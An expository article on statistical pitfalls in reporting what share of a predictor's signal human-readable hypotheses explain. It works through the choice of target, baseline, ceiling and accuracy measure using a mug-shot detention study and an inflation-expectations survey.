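# Statistical pitfalls in estimating how much of a predictor's signal readable hypotheses explain

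## What does it mean to say that hypotheses explain a share of a predictor's signal?

Machine-learning models often predict human behaviour better than any theory people have written down. But their forecasts come from up to millions of parameters, with no reasons given. Economists and computer scientists have therefore developed procedures that turn what a model has learned into statements people can read and test, such as that judges detain well-groomed defendants less often. Researchers who find a few such statements usually want to know how much of the model's predictive signal they account for, and report the answer as a percentage.

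To calculate the percentage, a researcher has to decide what counts as explaining nothing, what counts as explaining everything, and how to measure accuracy. The result also depends on how the hypotheses were selected, how much they overlap, and who decided which cases they fit. The most basic choice is what the percentage is a percentage of. There are two reasonable answers, and in one prominent study they differ by more than a factor of two.

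### Mug shots, a neural network and two named features

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied pretrial hearings in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where a judge decides shortly after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. The outcome y is 1 if the judge detains the defendant and 0 if the judge releases them. Judges detained about 23% of defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a neural network, the predictor, to predict y from only the pixels of the mug shot x. The network assigns each photograph a probability of detention, m(x). By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Yet among defendants whose photographs were not used in training, judges detained those in the top quarter of m(x) 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the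 bottom quarter.

Something in the face therefore correlates with detention, but the network's output doesn't identify it. Comparing real photographs with high and low m(x) would not have helped much, because any two real faces differ in many ways unrelated to detention. Ludwig and Mullainathan instead built a model that generates realistic synthetic mug shots. They changed a synthetic face in small steps, each of which raised or lowered m(x) while keeping the face plausible. In one resulting pair, the predicted detention rates were 13% and 41%. Fifty-four paid online participants each looked at 50 such pairs, guessed which of the two people the judge would detain, and learned after every guess whether they were right. Their accuracy started close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. When they then described the difference in their own words, nearly 40% of them mentioned how well-groomed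 the person looked.

A description like this is a hypothesis, h(x), a readable statement that a person or a language model can score on each case by judging how far it holds. Here a separate group of 343 online workers rated real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. Using a separate group matters because people who study altered faces for long enough may read their own ideas into them. The workers' ratings showed that grooming is associated with both m(x) and judges' decisions.

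Ludwig and Mullainathan repeated the procedure after matching detained and released defendants on grooming. They retrained the predictor on the matched defendants so that the new altered pairs would show a different feature. About 22% of a fresh group of participants described the difference as a heavier or fuller face. The detention rate is 5.5 percentage points lower for the best-groomed quarter of defendants than for the least-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower for the heaviest-faced quarter than for the thinnest-faced.

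### Three measures of predictive performance

To calculate a share, we need a measure of how well something predicts. Three common measures are R-squared, AUC and log-loss, and each can be calculated from the four invented defendants in the table. The two columns on the right give yes-or-no scores for two invented hypotheses, which we use later.

| Defendant | Judge's decision, y | Prediction, m(x) | Unshaven? | Looks tired? |
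|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | detained (1) | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| B | detained (1) | 0.4 | no | yes |
| C | released (0) | 0.6 | yes | no |
| D | released (0) | 0.2 | no | no |

R-squared is the share of a target's variance that a set of variables explains. Without any information about the four defendants, the best guess for each is the average, 0.5. Every guess is then off by 0.5, and the squared errors add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1. The squared errors of the predictor m(x) add up to 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.8. The predictor removes 0.2 of the original 1, so its R-squared is 0.2.

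AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. A detained defendant can be paired with a released one in four ways. The detained defendant has the higher m(x) in three of these pairs (A and C, A and D, B and D) and the lower in one (B and C), so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every m(x) would change the squared errors but not the AUC. The mug-shot network has an AUC of 0.625.

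Log-loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual outcome, and lower is better. For A that probability is 0.8. For C, whom the judge released, it is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The four probabilities are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, their negative natural logarithms are 0.22, 0.92, 0.92 and 0.22, and the average is 0.57. Predicting 0.5 for every case would give 0.69. The penalty for a confident mistake grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

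A set of hypotheses produces a list of grooming scores, which must be combined into a single prediction. The usual method is a regression, which finds the weights that make a weighted sum of the scores fit the target as closely as possible. We then take the performance of that weighted sum as the performance of the hypotheses.

### The coverage formula

In absolute terms the numbers in this field tend to look dismal. The mug-shot network, for all the 20-point gap between its top and bottom quarters, has an R-squared of 0.0331 on judges' decisions. Much of what judges do depends on things a photograph does not contain, or on nothing systematic at all, and no hypothesis about faces could recover it. It would be unfair to hold hypotheses to a standard of perfect prediction, and so researchers measure them against what seems achievable:

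coverage = (performance of the hypotheses − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The baseline is the performance that counts as zero coverage, such as what guessing the average achieves. The ceiling is the performance that counts as full coverage, usually the predictor's own. Researchers choose both, and changing either one changes the measured coverage.

The formula adapts a measure from *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022), which defines an economic theory's completeness as the fraction of the predictable variation in people's behaviour that the theory captures. Completeness is calculated from prediction errors, so the terms are subtracted in the opposite order. The numerator is the error of a naive rule minus the error of the theory, and the denominator is the error of the naive rule minus the irreducible error, which is the lowest error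 that any rule could reach with the same information.

In one case, Fudenberg and colleagues used cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, to predict the values that 179 students had put on 50 lotteries. A naive rule, which predicts that people value a lottery at its average payout, has a mean squared error of 103.81. The theory brings this down to 68.43. No rule that gives one prediction per lottery could remove most of the remaining error, because the students disagreed with one another about the same lotteries. The best such rule predicts the average answer for each lottery and has an error of 65.58. The theory therefore achieves 35.38 of a possible reduction of 38.23, which makes it a little over 92% complete. A model of how people imitate coin flips is only 14% complete, because it lowers the error from 0.25 to 0.2492 when 0.2441 is possible.

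When the error is the mean squared error and the naive rule predicts the average, completeness is the theory's R-squared divided by the best achievable R-squared. This is because the naive error is then the variance of the outcome, and dividing the numerator and denominator of completeness by that variance gives the two R-squareds. This is the form that matters for the mug shots.

Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, a methods lecture for economists, apply the measure to hypotheses. They replace the theory with the set of hypotheses, and the irreducible error with the error of a flexible predictor that works from the raw data. With 179 answers per lottery, one can compute the best prediction directly. A substitute is needed for mug shots because almost every one shows a different face, so there aren't many decisions about the same photograph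 to average. Fudenberg and colleagues had already allowed for using machine learning in such cases.

### Reproducing the predictor, or recovering its power over the outcome

The formula does not specify what the hypotheses should predict. They could predict m(x), the predictor's output. In that case the researcher regresses m(x) on the scores, and coverage is the resulting R-squared, because the baseline is 0 and the ceiling is 1 (m(x) predicts itself perfectly). They could also predict the outcome y. The researcher then regresses y on the scores, separately regresses y on m(x), and divides the first R-squared by the second. Either result can be described as the share of the predictor's signal that the hypotheses explain.

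How well a hypothesis explains m(x) can differ greatly from how well it explains y. In the table of invented defendants, the two unshaven men have an average m(x) of 0.7 and the two shaven men an average of 0.3, and this split accounts for 80% of the variance of m(x). But the judge detained exactly one man of each pair, so "unshaven" explains none of the variance of y. It reproduces the predictor very well, including its mistakes on B and C. "Looks tired" accounts for only 20% of the variance of m(x) but separates the detained from the released without error, so its R-squared on y is 1, five times the predictor's.

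Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that grooming and heavy-facedness might correlate with the part of the network's prediction that has nothing to do with judges, and they report regressions on both targets, using 9,604 photographs held out from the network's training. Their tables allow the comparison for three sets of variables. The R-squareds are adjusted, which lowers them slightly for each variable in the regression, and the last column divides by the network's 0.0331.

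| Variables | R-squared on m(x) | R-squared on y | Share of the network's R-squared on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed and heavy-faced | 0.0603 | 0.0061 | 18% |
| Demographics, skin tone and four rated facial traits | 0.2195 | 0.0162 | 49% |
| All of these and participants' guesses about the judge | 0.2727 | 0.0218 | 66% |

The middle row is the most instructive because it covers what researchers knew before the network was built. The demographics are gender, age and race, and the four traits are attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness, which earlier psychological research had linked to how people react to faces. Together with skin tone, these variables explain about 22% of the variance of m(x), and gender alone explains 19.5%. By that measure, nobody had named a large part of the network's signal. On judges' actual decisions, the same variables reach about 49% of the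 network's R-squared, so the unnamed part looks much smaller.

Most of the gap arises because m(x) also varies in ways unrelated to y. A network trained on some 23,000 photographs will pick up chance patterns along with real ones, and both affect its output on new faces. The regression of detention on m(x) supports this. If m(x) were the true probability of detention given the face, defendants whose m(x) was 10 points higher would be detained 10 points more often. The estimated slope is 0.6963, so the actual difference is about 7 points, and the predicted rates are more spread out than detention rates warrant.

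To work out how much this matters, let b be the slope and suppose that all of the surplus variation in m(x) lies outside the named variables. The errors y − m(x) are then uncorrelated with the scores, so regressing y on the scores gives the same fitted values as regressing m(x) on them. Let V be the variance of those fitted values.

share of m(x) explained = V / Var(m)

R-squared of the scores on y = V / Var(y)

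R-squared of m(x) on y = b² × Var(m) / Var(y)

Dividing the second line by the third gives V / (b² × Var(m)), which is the share of m(x) explained, divided by b². The two kinds of coverage would agree if b were 1. Here b = 0.6963, so b² is 0.485 and the result is 0.2195 / 0.485, or about 45%. If the surplus variation had been spread evenly over the parts of m(x) that known features do and do not explain, the share on y would have stayed at 22%. The observed 49% therefore suggests that the network's excess lies almost entirely in the unexplained part, where one would expect to find noise.

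The remaining four points or so arise because the known features hold some information about judges that the network missed. Adding them to m(x) raises the R-squared on y from 0.0331 to 0.0370. Ludwig and Mullainathan found the same for heavy-facedness, which still predicts detention once m(x) is in the regression, even though people discovered it through the network's own output. Coverage on y counts such information toward the hypotheses' share, although strictly it is not part of the predictor's signal. Subtracting the extra 0.0039 from the known features' 0.0162 lowers their share from 49% to about 37%.

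The right target depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone auditing the network, perhaps because an agency is about to use it, should care about m(x), because its chance patterns would affect people as much as its sound ones. Someone who wants to understand judges should care about y. For that purpose, hypotheses don't need to reproduce the network's noise, so a low explained share of m(x) is weak evidence that much remains to be discovered.

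In practice, it is easy to confuse the share of performance on y with the share of variance in m(x). Dell and Rambachan define completeness through predictive performance, which in their setup means performance on y. They then describe about 78% of the predictive signal in the mug shots as unexplained by known facial features. That figure matches the share of variance in m(x) left unexplained by the known features and participants' guesses, which together explain 22%. Measured by R-squared on judges' decisions, known features leave only about half of the network's performance unexplained.

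## What should count as nothing explained, and what as everything?

Once a researcher has settled what the hypotheses should predict, coverage depends on where the researcher sets 0% and 100%. Dell and Rambachan report the accuracy of four models on the same held-out survey answers, so their results can show how much this choice matters.

The answers come from a study by the economist Peter Andre and four co-authors, who asked households to explain in their own words why they expected a given level of inflation. The outcome y is the inflation each household expected. Andre and his co-authors coded every answer by hand, which produced 479 features. Dell and Rambachan tried to recover this information automatically. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. A sparse autoencoder then converted each embedding into a longer list,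 in which most numbers are zero and each position ideally tracks a single idea. Dell and Rambachan chose about 20 of these machine features because they predicted expected inflation. For each feature, a language model compared answers that activated it with answers that did not, and named the difference. The resulting 20 concepts include pipeline shutdowns and blaming Biden for inflation.

The sample has 2,951 answers, of which 589 were held out. The "known covariates" are ten structured variables that don't come from the text.

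| Model | Number of variables | R-squared on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| Known covariates | 10 | 0.108 |
| Covariates and named concepts | 30 | 0.147 |
| Covariates and machine features | 30 | 0.167 |
| Covariates and hand-coded features | 489 | 0.184 |

Dell and Rambachan report that the concepts recover 51% of the hand coding's predictive signal. Their baseline is the covariates and their ceiling is the hand coding, so the share is (0.147 − 0.108) / (0.184 − 0.108), or 0.039 / 0.076. Other choices give other shares:

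| | Ceiling: hand coding (0.184) | Ceiling: machine features (0.167) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: known covariates (0.108) | 51% | 66% |
| Baseline: guessing the average (0) | 80% | 88% |

Only the 51% is Dell and Rambachan's own figure. The other three are calculations from their R-squareds.

In the bottom row, the model with the named concepts also contains the covariates, which alone reach 0.108 / 0.184, or 59%, of the hand-coded model's R-squared. Twenty worthless concepts would therefore have scored 59% against a baseline of zero. The 66% is a reasonable number, but it is the share of what the machine features added that remained after they were translated into words, whereas the 51% is the share of what the human coders added that the concepts recovered.

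### How far each choice moves the ratio

Let B be the baseline, H the performance of the hypotheses and K the ceiling. The covered and uncovered shares are

C = (H − B) / (K − B)

1 − C = (K − H) / (K − B)

If the ceiling moves from K to K′, only the denominator of the first line changes. If the baseline moves from B to B′, only the denominator of the second line changes. So

new ceiling: C′ = C × (K − B) / (K′ − B)

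new baseline: 1 − C′ = (1 − C) × (K − B) / (K − B′)

In the inflation survey, lowering the ceiling from 0.184 to 0.167 shrinks the gap between baseline and ceiling from 0.076 to 0.059, which raises the covered share from 51% to 66%. Lowering the baseline to zero instead widens the gap to 0.184 and raises the covered share to 80%.

The baseline therefore matters most when coverage is low, and the ceiling when coverage is high. If known variables account for half of the gap between a constant guess and the ceiling, moving them into the baseline doubles the uncovered share. A set of hypotheses with 90% coverage drops only to 80%, but a set with 60% drops to 20%.

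### Constant guesses

The easiest baseline to beat is guessing the same thing for every case. The best such guess is the average if accuracy is measured by squared error, and the most common class if it is measured by the percentage of correct answers.

Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, used the most common class as the baseline. A member of the team sorted 200 abstracts of econometrics papers by whether they matched their own research interests. A language model read half of the abstracts and proposed themes that distinguished the two groups, such as a focus on causal effects, and a human scored the other half for these themes. A regression on the scores classified 85% of the held-out abstracts correctly, compared with 71% for always guessing "no match" and 86% for a language model that read the abstracts directly. The themes therefore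 gained 14 of the 15 percentage points between the baseline and the language model, which is a coverage of 93%. With a coin toss as the baseline, coverage would have been 35 / 36, or 97%, because the themes would also have received credit for most abstracts not matching.

A constant guess used as a baseline also has to suit the measure. Modarressi and colleagues also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of abstracts labelled as matches that really match) and recall (the share of real matches that get the label). Always guessing "no match" finds no matches and has an F1 of 0, so it is a poor baseline here. Always guessing "match" does better. Modarressi and colleagues give its F1 as 0.29, but that is its precision. Its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.45. The themes have an F1 of 0.71 and the direct classification 0.74, so coverage is 96% with "no match" as the baseline and about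 90% with "match".

Some naive rules already contain a little theory. In the lottery example, the naive rule is the average payout, which uses the prizes and the probabilities. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the completeness paper, points out that prospect theory would look even more complete if the naive rule were a single guess for all lotteries.

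### Variables that people already knew about

If a researcher claims a discovery, the baseline should include what was already known. Otherwise the hypotheses get credit for that knowledge too. Dell and Rambachan also describe a study of case notes from Michigan's child protective services, in which five themes explain about 84% of the signal when chance is the baseline. The agency's structured records also help predict risk, so some of the 84% may repeat what is in them.

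The choice of baseline makes a large difference in the mug shot example. Dell and Rambachan cite 27% as the share of the network's output that grooming, heavy-facedness and all previously known features explain together. The known features account for 22 of those 27 points. If the baseline includes them, the newly measured variables (which here include participants' guesses about the judge) explain (0.2727 − 0.2195) / (1 − 0.2195), or about 7% of what was left.

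The 27% figure can still be valid for an audit of the network, where it doesn't matter whether psychologists named a feature decades ago or participants named it last year. In that case, known variables should count among the hypotheses, and the baseline should be a constant guess.

Known variables also do not belong in the baseline when the hypotheses explain why those variables predict the outcome. Suppose the inflation survey recorded party membership, and Republicans and Democrats expected different inflation rates because they had heard different accounts of what causes inflation. Including party in the baseline would then understate how much the hypotheses describing those accounts explain. Comparing R-squareds cannot show whether party affects expectations through the accounts or is merely correlated with them, because that is a causal question.

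The other two models should include everything in the baseline. Dell and Rambachan do this by including the ten covariates in every row. If the baseline used covariates and the ceiling used only the text, the ceiling could fall below the baseline, because the text may omit some of what the covariates record.

### Relationships that reverse within subgroups

Adding a known variable to the regression as a separate term may not be enough. Suppose two courts have equally many defendants, and in each court half the defendants are unshaven. The first court detains 60% of unshaven defendants and 40% of shaven ones, and the second does the opposite. Across both courts, judges detain half of each group, so "unshaven" has an R-squared of zero. So does the court, and so does a regression that includes both as separate terms. But a flexible predictor given the court and the defendant's face will reach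 an R-squared of 0.04. Relative to that predictor, the hypothesis has 0% coverage. If the regression also includes the product of the two variables, which lets the weight on "unshaven" differ between courts, coverage is 100%.

Such reversals can also prevent researchers from finding the hypothesis in the first place. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) tested this on summaries of US Congress bills. They built two collections of texts that differed in ten subtopics. Five subtopics belonged to the first collection before 2011 and to the second afterwards, and the other five did the reverse. The usual way to select machine features is a lasso, a regression that sets most weights to zero. Its F1 score for recovering the differences was 0.36, no better than the 0.38 from a control that showed a language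 model randomly chosen texts. Adding the product of each feature and the time period raised the score to 0.58. A language model that saw labelled examples of the true differences reached 0.79.

A second method subtracts each subgroup's average from the features and the outcome and gives rare subgroups more weight. It helps when a known variable creates a misleading association. Mentions of national parks, for instance, predict a politician's party partly because public land is unevenly distributed across states. In a test where the relevant topics were rare in one of the collections, this method raised the F1 from 0.23 to 0.53, while the product terms did not help. But it assumes a relationship has the same direction in every subgroup, and it scored only 0.34 in the reversal test.

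There is less evidence from real data. Xu and colleagues applied the second method to congressional speeches and to transcripts of mathematics lessons. Experts rated the helpfulness of hypotheses found only by this method at 3.1 out of 5 on average, against 2.5 for those found only by the ordinary lasso. Each average covers just five hypotheses, and two experts rated the hypotheses for each dataset. Both methods depend on the researcher to name the right covariates, and very fine subgroups leave too few cases to compare.

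For coverage, the model of the hypotheses should therefore let their weights vary with the known variables wherever a reversal is plausible. A flexible ceiling does this automatically. If the hypotheses' model can't, the share won't show whether a hypothesis or a product term is missing.

### Ceilings that are too low

When the predictor itself is the ceiling, coverage describes only that predictor. Reading coverage as a statement about judges or households is misleading, because the predictor may have missed much of what the data contain.

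Let q be the fraction of the achievable improvement over the baseline that the predictor delivers. Then

reported coverage = true coverage / q

Hypotheses that capture 30% of the achievable improvement will appear to explain 33% of the predictor's signal if the predictor delivers 90% of that improvement, and 75% if it delivers only 40%. Training the predictor badly makes the hypotheses look better. A worse predictor will probably also lead to worse hypotheses, which offsets some of this effect. But the people and language models that name the hypotheses also draw on knowledge from outside the predictor, so the improvement from the hypotheses may fall by a smaller proportion than the improvement from the predictor.

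One remedy is to set the ceiling with the strongest available model, given the same inputs. Modarressi and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which saw 100 labelled abstracts before classifying the rest. If a newer model, or the same model with more examples, classified 92% correctly instead of 86%, the coverage of the same themes would fall from 93% to 67% (14 / 21). They formally define the ceiling as the best possible prediction from the text, which keeps coverage between 0 and 1. They point out that estimated coverage can still fall outside this range, because a flexible model may overfit its training data and do worse on new cases than a simple regression on a few themes.

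Readers know what human coding consists of, which is an advantage, but it may not capture everything. Some of the 20 inflation concepts, including explicit blame of Biden and complaints about government "giveaways", predict expectations without closely matching any hand-coded feature. The hand-coded model also has to learn weights for 489 variables from at most 2,362 answers. With more answers, its R-squared of 0.184 might well rise, and the 51% would then fall unless the concepts improved equally.

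### The best attainable error

Ideally, the ceiling would be the best prediction possible from the inputs, which is usually far from perfect. Suppose that there are two equally common kinds of face, and that judges detain 13% of defendants with one kind and 33% of those with the other. The average is 23%, as in Mecklenburg County. The best possible R-squared is the variance of these probabilities divided by the variance of the decisions, or 0.01 / 0.177. Hypotheses that distinguished the two kinds of face perfectly would therefore have an R-squared of only 0.056.

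What counts as noise depends on the inputs and on the claim. In the lottery experiment, the best single prediction per lottery has an error of 65.58. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups by how they had valued five of the lotteries. With a separate prediction for each group, the error on the other lotteries was 55.45, so some of the apparent noise was stable disagreement between people. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) defines a theory's target by what the theory claims. A theory about one representative person has to come close to the best single prediction. A theory about a population of different people should predict the whole distribution of answers, including their spread.

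Fudenberg and colleagues estimate the best attainable error with a lookup table that predicts, for each distinct input, the average outcome for that input in the training data. They split the data into ten parts, build the table from nine, measure its error on the tenth, and repeat this until each part has been the test set. With enough observations for each distinct input, no other rule based on the same inputs can do noticeably better.

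With too few observations, the averages in the table are noisy and the estimated ceiling is too low. Fudenberg and colleagues measured this effect by rebuilding their tables from random subsamples. In the coin-flip experiment, people wrote down sequences of eight imaginary flips, and the task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. The data contain 21,975 sequences, and the first seven flips have 128 possible patterns. Guessing has an error of 0.25, and the best theory has an error of 0.2492. The last column below is calculated from Fudenberg and colleagues' errors, with the theory's error held fixed.

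| Share of the data used | Error of the lookup table | Apparent completeness of the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2592 | undefined |
| 20% | 0.2504 | undefined |
| 30% | 0.2479 | 38% |
| 50% | 0.2458 | 19% |
| 100% | 0.2441 | 14% |

With a fifth of the data or less, the supposed ceiling predicts worse than guessing. With 30% of the data, the same theory appears almost three times as complete as it does with all of it. The lottery data are less sensitive to sample size because they cover only 50 lotteries, but even there, a table built from a tenth of the data has an error of 69.47. Prospect theory's error is 67.38 in the 2019 version of the paper (68.43 in the published one), so the theory would appear more than 100% complete.

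Fudenberg and colleagues consider their full samples large enough. The error has nearly stopped falling by then, and an algorithm that copes better with small samples, bagged decision trees, reaches almost the same figure (0.2442). A rough calculation suggests that the coin-flip ceiling is still slightly low. An average of n outcomes with variance σ² has an expected squared error of σ² / n, so a table with k rows and n training cases in total has an excess error of about

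σ² × k / n

With k = 128, σ² of about 0.24 and 90% of the sequences used for training, the excess is about 0.0016, which puts the best attainable error near 0.2425. The same formula matches the measured errors to within about 0.0002 for every subsample of 20% or more. With 0.2425 as the ceiling, the theory would be about 11% complete instead of 14%.

Photographs and free text need a flexible predictor instead of the lookup table, and its accuracy is only a lower bound on what is achievable. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, points out that more training data could raise this accuracy, and suggests varying the amount of data to see how much more would help. If the predictor is still improving when it has used all the available data, the reported coverage is probably too high.

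## Why do R-squared, AUC and log-loss give different shares?

Even with the target, the baseline and the ceiling settled, a researcher still has to choose a measure of accuracy, and this choice can move a share by 20 percentage points. Ludwig and Mullainathan ran into this before they had any hypotheses. They wanted to know how much of the predictable part of judges' decisions can be predicted from the defendant's face, so they compared the mug-shot network with a larger model that also uses the current charge, prior record, age and gender. The network has an AUC of 0.625 and the larger model has 0.780. Since guessing gives 0.5, the face accounts for

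(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 44.6%

of the predictable signal. The R-squareds are 0.03 and 0.11, which makes the share 0.03 / 0.11, or 27.3%.

The same thing happens with the facial features that were known before the network was built. They reach 49% of the network's R-squared on judges' decisions. Their AUC is 0.586, so by AUC their share is 0.086 / 0.125, or about 69%.

Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that R-squared, unlike AUC, also reflects calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. A model is calibrated if judges detain 30% of the defendants to whom it gives a 30% probability of detention, and the same holds for every other probability. Calibration is not the main reason the two measures give different shares, and they would differ even if every model were perfectly calibrated.

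### The square rule

Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 among both released and detained defendants, but the mean is higher by d among those detained. Let p be the share of defendants whom judges detain.

The difference between the scores of a random detained defendant and a random released one is normal with mean d and variance 2. AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

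AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. Near zero, Φ rises with a slope of 1 / √(2π), so for small d

AUC − 0.5 ≈ d / (2√π)

For R-squared, we split the variance of the scores into a part within the two groups, which is 1, and a part between them, which is p(1 − p)d². The squared correlation between score and outcome is the between part divided by the total:

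R-squared = p(1 − p)d² / (1 + p(1 − p)d²) ≈ p(1 − p)d²

*Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d* (Salgado, 2018) gives the same exact conversions, with tables for several values of p.

For weak signals, AUC's excess over 0.5 grows roughly in proportion to d, the separation between the two groups, while R-squared grows roughly with d². The R-squared share is therefore roughly the square of the AUC share. If the hypotheses separate the groups half as much as the predictor does, they cover about 50% of its signal by AUC and about 25% by R-squared.

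Ludwig and Mullainathan's regressions on judges' decisions allow a check. The shares below are shares of the network's performance.

| Variables | AUC | AUC share | AUC share squared | R-squared share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rated facial traits | 0.549 | 39% | 15% | 15% |
| Gender, age and race | 0.560 | 48% | 23% | 31% |
| Gender, age, race and skin tone | 0.571 | 57% | 32% | 36% |
| All of these | 0.586 | 69% | 47% | 49% |

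The rule works well for the facial traits and for the full set. It is furthest off for gender, age and race, probably because most of their signal comes from gender, which has only two values. A yes-or-no variable can't rank two defendants who share a value, and AUC counts such a pair as half right. This lowers the AUC of yes-or-no hypotheses, sometimes enough to bring their AUC share down to their R-squared share. For example, suppose a predictor sorts defendants into four equal groups with detention rates of 8%, 16%, 24% and 32%, and a hypothesis only separates the lower two groups from the upper two. Its share is then 80% by both R-squared and AUC.

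The rule also works in reverse, so a modest R-squared share could look better as an AUC share. Grooming and heavy-facedness together reach 18% of the network's R-squared on judges' decisions. The square root of 0.18 is about 0.42, so their AUC share would probably be near 42%.

The rule also applies to small improvements. In an example from *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models*, a new marker raises a model's AUC from 0.822 to 0.841, which increases its distance from 0.5 by about 6%. R-squared rises from 0.306 to 0.344, or about 12%. Increasing a number by 6% increases its square by about 12%.

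### Where the square rule fails

AUC cannot exceed 1, so it rises little once a predictor is already very good. *The Genetic Interpretation of Area under the ROC Curve in Genomic Profiling* (Wray, Yang and colleagues, 2010) calculates the AUC of a genetic test that captures all, half or a quarter of the genetic variance in the risk of a disease. For unipolar disorder, the AUCs are 0.84, 0.74 and 0.67. The AUC share for half the variance is 0.24 / 0.34, or 71%, and its square is 50%, as the rule predicts. For Crohn's disease, the AUCs are 1.00, 0.95 and 0.86. The AUC share for half the variance is then 90%, and its square is 81% instead of 50%.

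The same AUC can therefore correspond to very different shares of genetic variance. Wray and colleagues estimate that a test with an AUC of 0.75 captures 74% of the genetic variance for bladder cancer, where the highest possible AUC is 0.79, but only 10% for Crohn's disease.

The face's shares of 44.6% and 27.3% do not fit the rule either, because 44.6% squared is about 20%, not 27.3%. Flattening does not explain the mismatch. Judges detained 23.3% of defendants, and at that rate the exact formulas convert AUCs of 0.586 and 0.625 to R-squareds of 0.017 and 0.035, close to the reported 0.0162 and 0.0331. For the larger model, they convert an AUC of 0.780 to an R-squared of 0.176, but the reported figure is 0.11.

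Scores that aren't normal can't account for this difference on their own. For any calibrated predictor, whatever the shape of its distribution, let D be the average absolute difference between the probabilities of two randomly chosen cases, and let V be the variance of the probabilities. Then

AUC − 0.5 = D / (4p(1 − p))

R-squared = V / (p(1 − p))

D can be at most 2/√3 times the standard deviation, a limit that a uniform distribution reaches. Combining these facts gives

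R-squared ≥ 12p(1 − p)(AUC − 0.5)²

For an AUC of 0.780 and a detention rate of 23.3%, a well-calibrated model must have an R-squared of at least 0.168. A model with this AUC and an R-squared of only 0.11 ranks defendants well but must be badly calibrated. Ludwig and Mullainathan calculated the 0.11 from a linear regression on the two models' predictions, which can correct predictions that are too spread out but not a curved relationship with detention. If a curved relationship explains the low R-squared, a better-calibrated version of the larger model would have an R-squared of at least 0.168, and the face's share would fall from 27% to about 20%. Alternatively, the AUC and the R-squared may come from slightly different models or samples.

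### Log-loss and the pseudo-R-squareds

Log-loss usually sides with R-squared. If a calibrated predictor gives a case the probability m instead of the average p, the expected log-loss for that case falls by

m ln(m / p) + (1 − m) ln((1 − m) / (1 − p)) ≈ (m − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

The approximation holds when m is close to p. Averaged over all cases, the right-hand side is half the R-squared. The factor of one half cancels in a share, so for weak, calibrated signals the log-loss share is nearly the same as the R-squared share. Guessing the average detention rate in Mecklenburg County gives a log-loss of 0.543. A calibrated predictor with the network's R-squared of 0.0331 would lower it by only about 0.017. One with the known features' R-squared of 0.0162 would lower it by about 0.008, so the share is again 49%.

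R-squared and log-loss can rank hypotheses differently when probabilities are more extreme. Suppose judges detain 20% of defendants. One hypothesis applies to 2% of defendants, all of whom the judges detain. Another applies to 20%, all of whom the judges release. The first has the higher R-squared (0.082 against 0.063), but the second lowers log-loss more (by 0.051 against 0.033). Whatever the ceiling, the first therefore explains a larger share of the signal by R-squared, and the second explains a larger share by log-loss.

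Log-loss has no familiar upper limit, so statisticians have invented several "pseudo-R-squareds" for yes-or-no outcomes. Let L₀ be the log-loss of always predicting the average outcome and L the model's log-loss.

McFadden's R-squared = (L₀ − L) / L₀

Cox and Snell's R-squared = 1 − exp(−2(L₀ − L))

Nagelkerke's R-squared is Cox and Snell's divided by its largest possible value, so that a perfect model reaches 1. Tjur's R-squared is the average predicted probability among the positive cases minus the average among the negative ones, and doesn't use log-loss.

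These measures can differ a lot for the same model. For weak signals, Cox and Snell's is close to the ordinary R-squared, while McFadden's is about R-squared / (2L₀). McFadden's is therefore 28% lower than R-squared when half the cases are positive, and about equal to it when a fifth are.

The differences matter less for shares, because a share divides the hypotheses' figure by the predictor's, so any factor that multiplies both cancels. A McFadden share is therefore exactly the log-loss share, and a Nagelkerke share is exactly the Cox and Snell share. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) describes a defect in the McFadden R-squared, which is below 1 even for a perfect model when the outcome is a count, such as a number of arrests. This defect also cancels, because it lowers the R-squared by the same factor for every model of the same data.

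Li (2026), in *An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias*, raises a more serious objection for continuous outcomes, such as a household's expected inflation rate. Changing the units adds a constant to every model's log-loss, which changes McFadden's R-squared and can push it outside the range from 0 to 1. Coverage avoids this problem if the researcher uses differences in log-loss throughout, because the constant cancels in (L₀ − L) for both the hypotheses and the predictor.

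### One invented data set on every scale

Suppose judges detain 200 of 1,000 defendants. A predictor sorts the defendants into quarters with detention rates of 4%, 12%, 20% and 44%. A set of hypotheses also sorts them into quarters, but less well, with rates of 12%, 16%, 24% and 28%. The hypotheses' predictions equal these rates.

The table compares the hypotheses with three versions of the predictor. The calibrated version predicts the actual rate in each quarter. Another predicts 64% instead of 44% for the top quarter, and the third predicts 0.01% instead of 4% for the bottom quarter. The percentages in brackets are the hypotheses' coverage when each version is used as the ceiling. R-squared here comes from the squared errors of the predictions, without fitting a regression.

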